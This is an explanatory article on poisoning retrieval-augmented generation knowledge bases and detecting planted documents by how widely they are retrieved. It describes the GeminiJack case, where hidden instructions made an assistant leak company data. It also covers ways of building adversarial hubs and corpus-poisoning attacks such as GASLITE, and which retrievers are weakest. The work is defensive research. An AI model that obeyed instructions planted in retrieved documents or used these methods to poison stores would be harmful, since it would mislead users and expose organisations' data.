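# Detecting poisoned knowledge-base documents by how widely they are retrieved, and where this fails

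## How a knowledge base is searched and how it is poisoned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each query using documents fetched from a knowledge base. This lets the model use recent or private information that was not in its training data. It also gives anyone who can add a document to the knowledge base some influence over the answers.

A company's assistant might search a shared document store before answering staff questions. One employee asks how many days of holiday carry over into next year, another how to reset a password, and a third when a supplier's invoice is due. The same page is retrieved each time, though it has little to do with any of these subjects. Someone planted it, and it contains an instruction to send readers to an outside website to "verify" their accounts. This is a poisoned document, one that an attacker has added or altered to influence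 what the system retrieves or says. Its retrieval for such different questions is a clue that it is poisoned, because few legitimate pages would appear for all three.

The company is invented, but researchers have found weaknesses of this type in real products. In June 2025 the security firm Noma Security discovered one, which it named GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of workplace assistants. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, an attacker could hide instructions in a shared document, a calendar event or an email. When an employee later ran a routine search, the assistant retrieved the item, followed the instructions, searched the company's files for sensitive terms and leaked what it found through the address of an image. The employee did not have to click anything. Google has since patched the flaw.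 SC Media lists similar weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack's AI assistant and Gemini for Workspace.

### From a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system cuts each file into chunks, since embedding models accept only a limited length of text. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* lists a default chunk length of 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Each chunk shares 400 tokens with the next, so most passages end up in two chunks. Research on poisoning usually treats each indexed piece as a "document", whatever the length of the original file.

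An embedding model then turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system stores these lists in an index. When a query arrives, the same model embeds the query, and the system compares it with the stored chunks. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity. For a query embedding q and a document embedding d it is

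cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q · d multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

OpenAI's guide compares three sentences with the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65% on cosine similarity but 0% on the guide's measure of keyword overlap. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 43% on cosine similarity. A remark about a delicious moon cake scores 28%, yet it has the highest keyword overlap of the three, at 40%. Keyword search would therefore rank the cake remark above the lunar landing sentence, which embedding search would put first.

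The system keeps the k highest-ranked documents, or top-k. OpenAI's service returns at most 10 by default, and developers can raise that to 50. Microsoft's *Common retrieval augmented generation (RAG) techniques explained* (2025) describes further steps that many systems add. Hybrid search runs a keyword search alongside the embedding search and merges the two rankings. Reranking uses a second model to rescore the top candidates for relevance to the query and keeps a shorter list. These steps matter for security because they change which documents reach the language model. A text that an attacker has tuned to score well on embeddings may do poorly on keywords, or the reverse.

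Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, describe retrieval-augmented generation in two steps. A retriever R takes the query q and the knowledge base D and returns the top-k documents, D_q. A generator G, the language model, then produces the response y = G(q, D_q). This process is vulnerable because the retrieved documents enter the model alongside the user's question, and the model cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions in them. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, point out that the system places retrieved passages in the model's context as trusted evidence, which makes the document store a security boundary.

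### Who can add documents, and why they would

An attacker does not need to break into a knowledge base that takes in outside material. Pathak and Sharma point out that working systems constantly take in text from partly open sources, such as wikis, forums, support tickets, user uploads and crawled web pages. In the GeminiJack case, an email or a calendar invitation was enough. Some sources are much more open than others, so a law firm's curated library is a harder target than an index that adds every incoming support ticket.

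Papers also differ in what they assume the attacker knows and can do. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source scanner from Cisco, assumes an attacker who can insert or modify items, sample typical user queries and identify the embedding model. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who chooses some questions and a wrong answer to each, then adds one document per question without knowing which embedding model or language model the system uses. This attacker cannot change existing documents, the search system or the user's wording.

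Arzanipour and colleagues divide the aims of poisoning into two types. The first is to produce false, misleading or harmful output, such as the wrong bank account in an answer about invoices. The second is to make particular content, such as a brand name, appear whatever the user asked, and this covers most spam. Hidden instructions, as in GeminiJack, can also make the assistant leak data or take some other action for the attacker. An attacker may instead want to make the search worse. A junk page that appears in every top ten leaves only nine places for useful documents. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes attacks meant to make a system refuse legitimate questions.

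All of these depend on retrieval. Arzanipour and colleagues define poisoning as successful when at least one planted document appears in the top-k for the attacker's target query. This is a weak criterion, because the model may still ignore the document or base its answer on the other results. But a document that never reaches the top-k cannot affect any answer.

### Four kinds of reach

Poisoned documents vary widely in how many queries retrieve them, and this determines whether a detector based on breadth of retrieval can catch them. The company's document store can provide an example of a poisoned document that many queries retrieve and one that few do.

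| Kind | Example | Queries that retrieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal hub | A page that surfaces for questions about holidays, passwords and invoices | Almost any |
| Topic-specific hub | A page of false expenses rules that surfaces for questions about meals, mileage, hotels and receipts | Many on one topic, few on others |
| Single-question document | A page giving a false bank account for one named supplier | One question and its close rewordings |
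| Coordinated group | Ten pages, uploaded from different accounts, that all give the same false bank account | The same one question for every page; together they fill its top ten |

A hub is a document that appears in the top-k results for far more queries than the average document. Hubs also arise without an attacker, because of the geometry of embeddings. Xu and colleagues cite one attack, AGGD, that searches for a single passage that will be retrieved across queries and subjects the attacker has never seen. An attacker can also target a hub at one subject, and Habler and colleagues give medical and financial advice as likely choices. A topic-specific hub appears for fewer queries, which makes it less conspicuous, but it still reaches every user who asks about that subject.

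Single-question poison has the narrowest reach, though it can still do great harm if the question is about where to send a payment. Its drawback for the attacker is that nine legitimate results may appear beside the planted one and contradict it. Coordinated poisoning removes that drawback. Each of Pathak and Sharma's planted documents looks unremarkable by itself, but ten of them can take all ten places for the chosen query, so the model receives no legitimate documents.

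An attack's aim does not determine how widely its document is retrieved. Any of the four kinds of document can carry a hidden instruction. Habler and colleagues cite GeminiJack among the incidents that motivate their hub detector. As Infosecurity Magazine describes that attack, though, the planted item only had to appear in the results of one ordinary search, so it did not need to be a hub.

Many papers study narrow attacks. Xu and colleagues reviewed 64 papers whose main subject is an attack on RAG. In 33, the attacker targets queries or records fixed in advance, and in the other 31, the attacker seeks an effect across queries not yet known. Both counts include attacks that extract private data, so they are only a rough guide to research on poisoning. They also don't measure how often either kind of attack occurs in practice.

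### The breadth monitor and its two assumptions

Checking a document's text works against crude poisoning attacks. Some of these swap tokens in a passage until its embedding lands where the attacker wants it, which produces gibberish. Pathak and Sharma caught all of their gibberish documents with a filter on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The filter caught none of the planted documents they wrote as ordinary prose, which had a median perplexity of 33, lower than the 41 for legitimate text. The general reason, according to *RAGSentinel* (2026), is that the attacker writes the text and so controls every signal that a check on the text alone can use.

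A language model can do the reading instead, but *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) estimates that screening every page retrieved by three research agents would raise their costs by 33 to 61%.

A breadth monitor examines how widely a document is retrieved rather than how it is worded. It runs a large set of test queries, records the top-k for each, and calculates each document's hit rate, the share of test queries whose top-k contains it. It may also measure spread, which is how evenly a document's hits fall across different groups of queries. It then flags documents whose hit rate, spread or both are unusually high. Suppose the company runs 1,000 test queries. The holiday policy appears in 30 of the result lists, nearly all for questions about leave, while the planted page appears in 400, for questions of every sort. In a blog post introducing the Cisco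 scanner, Chang, Habler and Narajala describe the target as items that are statistically "too popular" to be true.

Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 describe attacks that begin by poisoning the knowledge base, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers describe defences that act mainly at that point. They recommend that defenders look at behaviour across queries, among other signals, because fluent poisoned text no longer looks abnormal.

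The method works only if poisoned documents are retrieved widely and legitimate ones are not. Habler and colleagues report that hubs appear for 20 to 50% of queries or more, and they expect normal documents to appear for 2 to 5%. The second range looks too high for most stores. If each query returns k documents from a store of N, the average hit rate is k/N. Two of the paper's benchmarks return 20 results from about 5,000 items, so the average is 0.4%. With 20 results from a million documents, it would be 0.002%. The gap between a universal hub and an average document is therefore wider than the paper suggests.

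Averages can mislead here, though, because the monitor has to separate hubs from the most popular legitimate documents, not from the average one. A company glossary or a general help page may legitimately match many queries, and each such page breaks the second assumption and can set off a false alarm. The first assumption holds almost by definition for universal hubs, but only within one subject for topic-specific hubs. It fails for single-question documents and for each member of a coordinated group.

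Some defenders assume instead that poison is unusually specific. Arzanipour and colleagues describe a filter that removes documents retrieved almost exclusively for a small set of queries. They credit it to a paper by Tan and colleagues, but Xu and colleagues class that paper as an attack, so the attribution is doubtful. The filter would risk removing honest documents, since a page about one supplier's contract is also retrieved for very few questions.

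### Recall, false-positive rate and AUC

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works at a given alarm threshold. Recall is the share of poisoned documents it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents it flags. Suppose a store holds 10 poisoned documents and 10,000 legitimate ones, and the monitor flags 8 of the poisoned documents and 100 of the legitimate ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 1%, but only about one in 13 of the documents sent to a reviewer is poisoned. In a store of a million documents, the same false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

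Recall means little without the false-positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which tests screening of AI agents' stored memories, therefore gives both equal prominence. It criticises the more common practice of reporting only how often attacks succeed. That figure mixes the detector's performance with the model's own resistance and omits the detector's effect on harmless content.

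Both numbers change when the threshold moves. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", sums up performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a random poisoned document a higher score than a random legitimate one. If two poisoned documents score 9 and 4, and three legitimate ones score 5, 3 and 2, there are six pairs to compare. The poisoned document scores higher in every pair except 4 against 5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

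An AUC depends heavily on which legitimate documents go into the comparison. A classifier that Pathak and Sharma trained to recognise coordinated groups scored 1.00 against ordinary legitimate material, but 0.46 against legitimate niche uploads from the same thinly covered regions of the embedding space. Even a high AUC can leave many legitimate documents to review. At an AUC of 0.995, a random legitimate document outscores a random poisoned one 0.5% of the time, so in a store of a million documents, about 5,000 legitimate documents on average rank above each poisoned one.

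## Why a planted document can be retrieved for unrelated queries

An embedding search ranks documents by similarity alone, so a planted page can appear for questions about holidays, passwords and invoices without answering any of them. It only has to be more similar to each question than the weakest document that would otherwise make the list. Write s_k(q) for the similarity between a query q and its k-th best legitimate document. A planted document d enters the top-k for q when

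cos(q, d) > s_k(q).

One document can satisfy this condition for thousands of unrelated queries because embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. On a flat map, a town can be the nearest neighbour of at most six other towns, but this limit rises steeply with the number of dimensions.

### Hubs in high-dimensional data

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) explained how some points end up among the nearest neighbours of very many others without any attacker. For a data set D, they define N_k(x) as the number of other points in D that have x among their k nearest neighbours. In retrieval, the equivalent count is the number of queries that have document x among their k nearest neighbours, and dividing it by the total number of queries gives the hit rate. Every point has exactly k nearest neighbours, so the average of N_k is k. The number of dimensions affects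 how unevenly N_k is distributed across the points.

In one simulation, 10,000 points were scattered at random, and each was given a list of its five nearest neighbors. In three dimensions, most points appeared in roughly five lists, much as they would if the neighbors had been chosen at random. In 100 dimensions, a few points appeared in hundreds of lists. Skewness measures this imbalance; it is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows as the right-hand tail lengthens. For normally distributed points compared by Euclidean distance, skewness rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. Across 50 real data sets, skewness also tended to rise with the number of dimensions (a rank correlation of 0.62), and it was more strongly correlated with the number of dimensions in which the data really vary (0.80).

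Points near the centre of the data appear on more nearest-neighbour lists. In 100-dimensional normal data with unit variance, almost every point lies about 10 units from the mean, because a hundred small deviations add up to roughly the same total each time. Such a point is about 14.1 units from another random point, and that distance typically varies by only about 0.9. A point 8.6 units from the mean, two standard deviations closer than usual, averages about 13.2 units from a random point. This gap of nearly one unit exceeds the normal variation, so the point gets onto many lists. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, beyond some number of dimensions, the gap keeps growing as the number rises.

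Real data usually form clusters, and hubs tend to sit near the centre of their own cluster rather than that of the whole dataset. An attacker can therefore aim a planted document at the centre of all queries or at the centre of one topic.

Hubs emerged in the simulations except when normally distributed points were compared by cosine similarity, the measure that most embedding searches use. Unlike embeddings, those points surround the origin evenly, so no direction is more central than any other.

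### The narrow cone and the average query

Many embedding models crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, credit the finding to Ethayarajh's earlier work on language models. If a model used all directions equally, two random texts in a 768-dimensional space would have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0. In one text model Li and colleagues examined, the average cosine similarity on a set of financial texts was 0.80.

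The average query points roughly along the cone's axis. A document that points the same way is moderately similar to every query, which can be enough to rank it above other documents. Suppose four numbers describe each question to the company's assistant. The first stands for whatever all staff questions have in common, and the other three stand for holidays, passwords and invoices. Questions about these three topics are then (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), and their average points in the direction (3, 1, 1, 1).

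Suppose the real holiday page matches the subject but not the question-like part, so its embedding is (0, 1, 0, 0). Its cosine with the holiday question is 1/√2, or 0.71. A planted page at (3, 1, 1, 1) scores 4/(√2 × √12), or 0.82. If the real password and invoice pages also lack the question-like part, the planted page ranks first for all three questions.

A better holiday page, at (1, 2, 0, 0), would score 0.95 on the holiday question and beat the planted page. But an equally good password page, at (1, 0, 2, 0), would score only 0.32 on that question, so the planted page would still come second. The same would be true of the other two questions. A system that returned two results would therefore show the planted page for all three questions, although one that returned only the top result would never show it.

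The more similar queries are to one another, the more similar their average direction is to them. If a large set of queries has an average pairwise cosine of ρ, the average cosine between those queries and their centre is √ρ. Since ρ is below 1, √ρ is larger than ρ, so the centre is closer to a typical query than other queries are. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for ImageBind, a model that places text, images and audio in one space. A random text had an average cosine of 0.219 with the other texts, so the formula predicts an average cosine of √0.219 ≈ 0.47 with the centre. The measured average for the text queries was close to this, at 0.454.

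The average similarity between images and their own correct captions was only 0.311. An image whose embedding sat at the centre of the caption embeddings would therefore be more similar to a typical caption than the picture it describes is. Zhang and colleagues could not place an image exactly there, but the ones they made still averaged 0.392.

### One image for 25,000 captions

To test such images, Zhang and colleagues used a collection of 5,000 pictures and 25,000 captions, with the captions as search queries. They averaged the embeddings of 100 randomly chosen captions and slightly altered an ordinary picture until its embedding was close to that average. They then added the picture to the collection and ran all 25,000 searches. Over 100 repetitions with ImageBind, the planted picture came first for 85% of captions on average and reached the top ten for 99%, far more than any natural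 hub in the collection.

The share of captions whose correct picture ranked first fell from 48% to 11%. The share whose correct picture ranked in the top ten fell only slightly, from 81.0% to 79.8%, because the hub took just one of the ten places. An operator who tracked only top-ten accuracy would barely notice the attack.

The average of the captions is a better target than any single caption. When Zhang and colleagues aimed a picture at the most central caption in their sample, the picture ranked first for only 12% of queries. A sample of 100 captions was enough to locate the average, and larger samples added little.

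The sample had to resemble the real queries, however. When it consisted of captions from a video collection, the hub ranked first for 36% of the test captions and in the top ten for 77%. When it consisted of text from a data set about bird species, those shares fell to 5% and 23%. The attacker also needed the target system's embedding model or a closely related one. Hubs built without access to ImageBind still ranked first for 77% of captions, but one of the models used to build them had the same image encoder. Against two models for which no closely related model was used, hubs built the same way ranked first for at most 0.2% of captions.

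Searching for images with an image gave a different pattern, like the second version of the holiday example. With a model called OpenCLIP-ViT, the hub's share of the queries depended heavily on how many results Zhang and colleagues counted:

| Results counted | Queries that retrieved the hub |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 4.1% |
| Top 3 | 34.6% |
| Top 5 | 61.0% |
| Top 10 | 90.7% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that image-to-image search is harder to attack because embeddings cluster by medium. In ImageBind, a random image had an average cosine similarity of 0.292 with other images but only 0.014 with texts. A planted image that stands out from other images for a text query may therefore not stand out for an image query. In that case, it ranks below a good match but still above mediocre ones.

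The 91% comes from a collection of only 200 images, so ten results cover a twentieth of it. In a larger collection, more legitimate images could fill those ten places, and the hub would probably appear in fewer result lists. The table still shows why k matters to a breadth monitor. A monitor that recorded only the first result would give this hub a hit rate of 4%, although a system that passes on ten results would show it to nearly everyone.

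### Why text is harder to poison universally

An attacker can move an image's embedding almost smoothly by changing the image in tiny steps, but changing a text means replacing tokens, which moves its embedding in jumps. There may be no text whose embedding is where the attacker wants it.

A second obstacle would remain even if the attacker could write a text for any position. Queries and passages are both text, so good passages tend to lie close to the questions they answer. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) tested a text model called E5 and found that even an unrelated statement had an average cosine of 0.685 with the queries. If the queries resemble one another about as much, a passage exactly at their centre would have an average cosine of √0.685, or about 0.83, with them. For two sample queries in the paper, the best genuine passages scored 0.91 and 0.86. This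 rough estimate suggests that a passage at the centre of all queries would not outrank the best genuine passages in E5.

Attackers have responded by planting several documents and dividing the queries among them. Zhong and colleagues introduced this method, called corpus poisoning, in 2023. They grouped sample queries by similarity and built one passage for each group. Later studies still divided the queries among documents but improved other parts of the method.

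Ben-Tov and Sharif developed a stronger attack, GASLITE, and tried it on nine text models. They gave the attacker 25,000 sample queries and tested the planted passages on about 7,000 others, in a store of 8.8 million passages. In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided 500 queries into equal-sized groups and wrote one text for each group, but they tested mainly on the same 500 queries. Li and colleagues used a refined version of the 2023 method against eight retrievers, most of them built on large language models. In *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026) attacked a system that retrieves 16 records from a store of 712,248 and uses them to design proteins from written requests.

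| Study | Planted documents | Queries | Counted if in | Share of queries reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | 1 | Unseen | Top 10 | 0% on most models |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | 100 | Unseen | Top 10 | 0.5% to 19% on seven models; 54% and 94% on two versions of Contriever |
| Geng and colleagues | 100 | Known to the attacker | Top 10 | 87% to 99.6%, all on Contriever |
| Li and colleagues | 50 | Unseen | Top 20 | 0% to 55% on seven models; 89% to 99.5% on Contriever |
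| Koilakos and colleagues | 1,500 | Not known to the attacker | Top 16 | 14% or 60%, depending on phrasing |

Nearly all of the very high figures come from Contriever, an older retrieval model that many poisoning papers use. Systems that use it usually rank by dot product instead of cosine similarity. The dot product of q and d equals |q| |d| cos(q, d), so a document with a very long vector gets a high score for every query that points even slightly in its direction, and in a narrow cone nearly all queries do. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that their successful passages against such models had unusually long vectors. When they filtered out any passage whose vector was longer than every legitimate one, even a version of the attack designed to evade the filter reached only about 10% of queries, although it targeted single topics, which is easier. Results on Contriever are therefore a poor guide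 to systems that use cosine similarity.

The results of Geng and colleagues in the table are hard to compare with the others because the attacker already knew the queries. The researchers also consider an attacker who builds the texts from one set of queries and uses them against another, unseen set, but the table does not cover that case. When a language model reworded all 500 known queries, the share of queries the texts reached fell from 87% to 73% on MS MARCO, a set of real web searches, and by less than two percentage points on the other three data sets. This test shows that the texts can still be retrieved when queries are reworded, but not that they would be retrieved for questions on new subjects.

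Newer retrievers were more resistant in tests by Li and colleagues. With 50 planted documents, at least one reached the top 20 for between 0.3% and 11% of queries on Qwen3, depending on the data set, and for none on GTE. These figures are best read as a minimum because the attack was an older one. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison on MS MARCO, the original 2023 method stayed below 6% with 100 passages, while GASLITE did much better on most models. Li and colleagues also planted the documents built for each retriever in the stores of the other seven. Each transfer reached under 1% of queries, so an attacker who guesses the wrong model gains almost nothing this way.

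The narrow cone's importance for text is less clear. Among models that use cosine similarity, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that those with more crowded embeddings tended to be easier to attack. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.91) between crowding and poisoning on MS MARCO, but no comparable correlation on their other two data sets, and they compared only seven retrievers. Crowding also raises the scores of legitimate documents, so it does not automatically favour the planted one. Li and colleagues also retrained a model to spread its embeddings out, which cut the average cosine from 0.80 to 0.14 without harming search quality. They tested it on misspelled and reworded queries but did not report a poisoning test, so it is still unknown whether spreading embeddings out would stop hubs.

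In the protein study, planted records reached more requests when the genuine records matched those requests less closely. For requests that followed the same template as the stored records, the 16th-best genuine record had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the request, and the planted records reached 14% of requests. For requests in free wording, the similarity was 0.83, and the same number of planted records reached 60%. Their reach also grew when Koilakos and colleagues removed some of the genuine records. A small knowledge base, or one that covers its users' questions poorly, is therefore easier to poison broadly than a large one with many close matches.

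### Reach per document

In text, then, "universal" poisoning usually means a group of documents that together cover many queries, though each covers only a small region. In the table, a query counts as reached if any planted document appears, whereas a breadth monitor scores each document separately. Geng and colleagues assigned about five of the 500 queries (1%) to each text. When they used a standard clustering method instead, two of the groups held a total of 54 queries, and the two texts written for those groups reached only 54% of those queries.

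On models that use cosine similarity, GASLITE's best result was to reach 18.6% of unseen queries with 100 passages. If no two passages reached the same query, their average hit rate was about 0.19%. Overlap would raise that figure, but there is probably little because the attack gives each passage its own group of queries. In a store of 8.8 million passages, with ten results per query, the average passage has a hit rate of about 0.0001%, so the average planted passage is retrieved more than a thousand times as often. Its hit rate is still far below the 20 to 50% that Habler and colleagues report for hubs, and it would appear only about twice in 1,000 test queries.

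## Measuring how widely a document is retrieved

A document's hit rate depends on the test queries. The same expenses page might appear in a tenth of the results for one set of queries and in none for another. Anyone who builds a breadth monitor therefore has to choose the test queries before deciding how to score the results.

### Where the test queries come from

A log of users' past questions is the most direct source of test questions. But a new system has no log, and privacy rules may prevent the use of an existing one. A log also covers only what users have already asked about, so it can contain thousands of questions about holidays and none about a subject that staff will ask about next month.

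The usual substitute is to pick random documents from the store and use their embeddings as queries. This takes little work and covers the same topics as the store, but documents are not questions. In the earlier example with four numbers, the planted page at (3, 1, 1, 1) had a cosine of 0.82 with the holiday question, largely because both shared the question-like part. Its cosine with a plain holiday page at (0, 1, 0, 0) is only 0.29, so a monitor that searched only with documents could miss that hub completely. The monitor also has to ignore each document's match with itself, which would otherwise add a retrieval to every sampled document's count.

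A third option is to use cluster centres as queries. An algorithm such as K-means sorts the stored embeddings into groups and averages each group to find its centre. Every subject then gets a query, including subjects that few people ask about. However, these averages are not real user queries, and natural hubs tend to sit near the centres of their clusters, so the queries favour both natural and poisoned hubs.

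Existing tools mix query sources. Habler and colleagues ran 10,000 queries per scan, half random documents and half cluster centres, and their scanner can add real queries where these exist. Three of their test collections held only about 5,000 items. If the scanner used 5,000 centres for those collections, each cluster held about one item, so the two halves of the query set were nearly the same.

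Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, used mainly questions as sentinels. They divided 100,000 documents from four public collections on finance, medicine and science into 500 topics, and took half of each topic's queries as sentinels. The simulated attacker targeted the other half, so the sentinels never included the exact queries under attack. Adding the 500 cluster centres brought the total to 5,571 sentinels. Only 328 topics contained any queries, so the other 172 had only their centre as a sentinel.

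People or language models can also write targeted probes. *Re:CAP* (2026), a method for auditing how well a RAG system covers the relevant material, uses probes that drop a constraint from the original query, add one, or look for contradictory evidence. The same kinds of probe could show whether a suspicious page keeps appearing as a question changes, although Re:CAP was not designed to find poisoned documents.

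Automatically reworded queries need checking, however. Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, tested ten methods meant to alter a query without changing its meaning. Reordering the words almost always produced a valid variation, but the four paraphrasing methods did so only 35 to 63% of the time. One of them turned "durable medical equipment" into "sustainable medical equipment".

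The results can change a lot depending on where the queries come from. In *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024) counted how often each document in a news archive, a web collection and Wikipedia appeared for real queries from a 2006 AOL search log. They then repeated the count with four sets of artificial queries. The correlation between the real and artificial counts ranged from 0.003 to 0.31. The artificial set that came closest used word sequences with query-like grammar, such as an adjective followed by a noun.

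Real queries also concentrated their hits on fewer documents than any of the artificial sets did. A monitor calibrated on artificial queries may therefore underestimate how widely a legitimate document can be retrieved. Sinha and colleagues used keyword search and an old log of web searches, so the gap may be smaller for embedding search in a company's own store, but that would need to be tested.

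Corrupted queries can also distort the measurement. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) reports that corrupting queries, for instance with random noise, made a video search system concentrate its results on hubs far more. Test queries should therefore be about as clean as the ones users send.

### When two queries count as different

Suppose a monitor for the company's assistant runs 1,000 queries, of which 50 are rewordings of one question about carrying over holiday and the other 950 are all different. The holiday policy is retrieved for those 50 and no others, so its hit rate is 5%. If the monitor instead counts each distinct question once, the policy is retrieved for one question out of 951, or about 0.1%. Counting the rewordings separately makes an ordinary page look about 50 times as widely retrieved.

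It is easy to mismeasure how widely a document is retrieved because people word the same question in many ways. In a data set that Penha and colleagues studied, crowd workers wrote an average of 57.7 different queries for each short description of what someone wanted to know.

Statisticians handle such repetition with an effective sample size. If M queries come in sets of m rewordings, and ρ is the correlation between the hits within a set, the queries carry about as much information as

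M / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 20 questions with 50 rewordings each, this gives 20 if the rewordings always retrieve the same documents (ρ = 1). At ρ = 0.5 it gives 39, still a long way from 1,000.

In practice ρ is below 1 because wording affects retrieval. Penha and colleagues found that query variations with the same meaning lowered the quality of results by about 20% on average. Rewordings are therefore worth running, but the monitor should average the hits within each set of rewordings before averaging across questions.

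Queries can differ in several ways:

- **Topic:** a question about holidays and one about invoices.
- **Form:** "zinc wilson's disease" and "how does zinc relate to wilson's disease", a pair from the same data set.
- **Length:** two words, or a pasted email.
- **Language:** the same question in English and in Polish.
- **Task:** finding one fact, or summarising every contract with a supplier.

Penha and colleagues classified the differences between pairs of queries that people had written for the same information need. About 57% changed only the wording. The other 43% changed the meaning, by making the query broader or narrower or by moving to another aspect of the subject. Even queries that share a label may therefore have different relevant documents.

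Published hub detectors group queries mainly by topic. Habler and colleagues cluster the query embeddings, and can also group queries by existing subject labels or by whether they are text or images. Pathak and Sharma assign each query to the topic of the documents that answer it.

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, divides queries in another way, into sensitive and harmless ones, and computes the share of a document's retrieval that comes from the sensitive side:

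sensitive frequency / (sensitive frequency + harmless frequency).

A value near 1 suggests a page written for a few dangerous questions. A universal hub, which appears equally often on both sides, would score 0.5, so this score is suited to finding narrowly targeted poison, not widely retrieved documents. No published detector appears to group queries by form.

Grouping queries by form, unlike grouping them by topic, would help find planted pages that are retrieved mainly for one form of question. A good holiday page should appear however an employee words the question, so hits across many forms aren't suspicious. But a planted page might behave like the protein records in the last section, which were retrieved for far more of the freely worded requests than of those that followed a template. Separate hit rates for each form would reveal such a page, which a test set written in a single style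 could miss.

### Counting hits and weighting them

With M test queries, the hit rate of document d is

hit rate(d) = (1/M) Σ_j 1[rank_j(d) ≤ k].

Here rank_j(d) is the position of d in the results for query j, and the bracket equals 1 when d is in the top-k and 0 otherwise.

Researchers in information retrieval were using almost the same measure long before RAG existed. In 2008, Azzopardi and Vinay, in *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, borrowed an idea from transport planning, where planners count how many jobs or restaurants people can reach from a given place. They treated each query as a bus route and each document as a stop, and defined a document's accessibility as

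A(d) = Σ_q o_q · f(rank_q(d)).

The weight o_q is the likelihood that someone issues query q, and f gives the value of each rank. In the simplest version, f is 1 for ranks down to a cut-off and 0 below it. If every query also has weight 1/M, the formula becomes the hit rate. The measure is now called retrievability, after another 2008 paper by Azzopardi and Vinay.

Most later work has used this measure to check whether a search engine treats documents fairly. But Azzopardi and Vinay had already noted that spammers might use tricks to get their pages retrieved for more queries, and that the operator should then adjust the system.

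*Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) sets the weight o_q to the number of users who issued the query. This is a sensible way to measure exposure, meaning how many people see a document, but a poor way to measure breadth, because a single question that the whole company asks every December would make the holiday policy look like a hub. A monitor can use the unweighted version to find hubs and the weighted version to decide which of them to deal with first.

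The function f can also give more weight to higher positions. Azzopardi and Vinay suggest 1/rank^β, which at β = 1 makes tenth place worth a tenth of first place. Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025), in *T-Retrievability*, use 1/log(1 + rank) over the top 100 results, which makes tenth place worth 29% of first. Habler and colleagues multiply a weight for rank by a weight for similarity, so a document that ranks high with a close match counts for more than one that barely makes the results.

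Weighting by rank makes sense for a person who reads from the top of a list and soon stops, but it is less convincing for RAG, where the language model receives all k documents at once. The OpenCLIP-ViT hub in the last section ranked first for only 4% of queries, but reached the top three for 35%, the top five for 61% and the top ten for 91%. With 1/rank weights, those shares imply a score between about 0.23 and 0.31, although nearly every user's top ten results would contain the hub. Sinha and colleagues note that most researchers use the plain count because weighted and unweighted scores correlated strongly in earlier studies, but an attacker would look for exceptions like this hub.

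#### What ordinary counts look like

The average hit rate is k/N, so rates from a small test store do not apply to a large one. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *With Argus Eyes* when they measured how often Wikipedia subjects appeared for related queries. With 50 results from a pool of 100, a subject had a 50% chance of appearing by luck. They enlarged the pool to 800, which cut that chance to about 6%.

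Retrieval counts vary widely around the average even when there is no attacker. *MINER* (2026) reports counts for 8,231 queries over 3,248 images, with ten results per query. An even distribution would give each image about 25 hits. The most popular image was retrieved 212 times, and 1.6% of the images were never retrieved.

In larger stores, most documents may never be retrieved. *HypRAG* (2026) describes a test with 6,980 real queries and 100,000 web passages. Ten results per query make 69,800 results, so at least 30% of the passages could not be retrieved. With one embedding model, 97.45% were never retrieved, and the remaining 2,550 or so were retrieved 27 times each on average. A count that would look alarming with one embedding model can therefore be ordinary with another.

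#### Scoring a document before it enters the store

A monitor can estimate a hit rate without adding the document to the index. For each sentinel q_j, it stores τ_j, the similarity between the sentinel and its current k-th result, which a new document must exceed to enter the top-k. Pathak and Sharma therefore score a candidate d as

h(d) = (1/M) Σ_j 1[cos(d, q_j) > τ_j],

the share of sentinels whose k-th result the document would beat. If 1,000 sentinels have k-th results with similarities around 0.80, and a new page scores above the relevant value for 120 of them, h(d) is 0.12.

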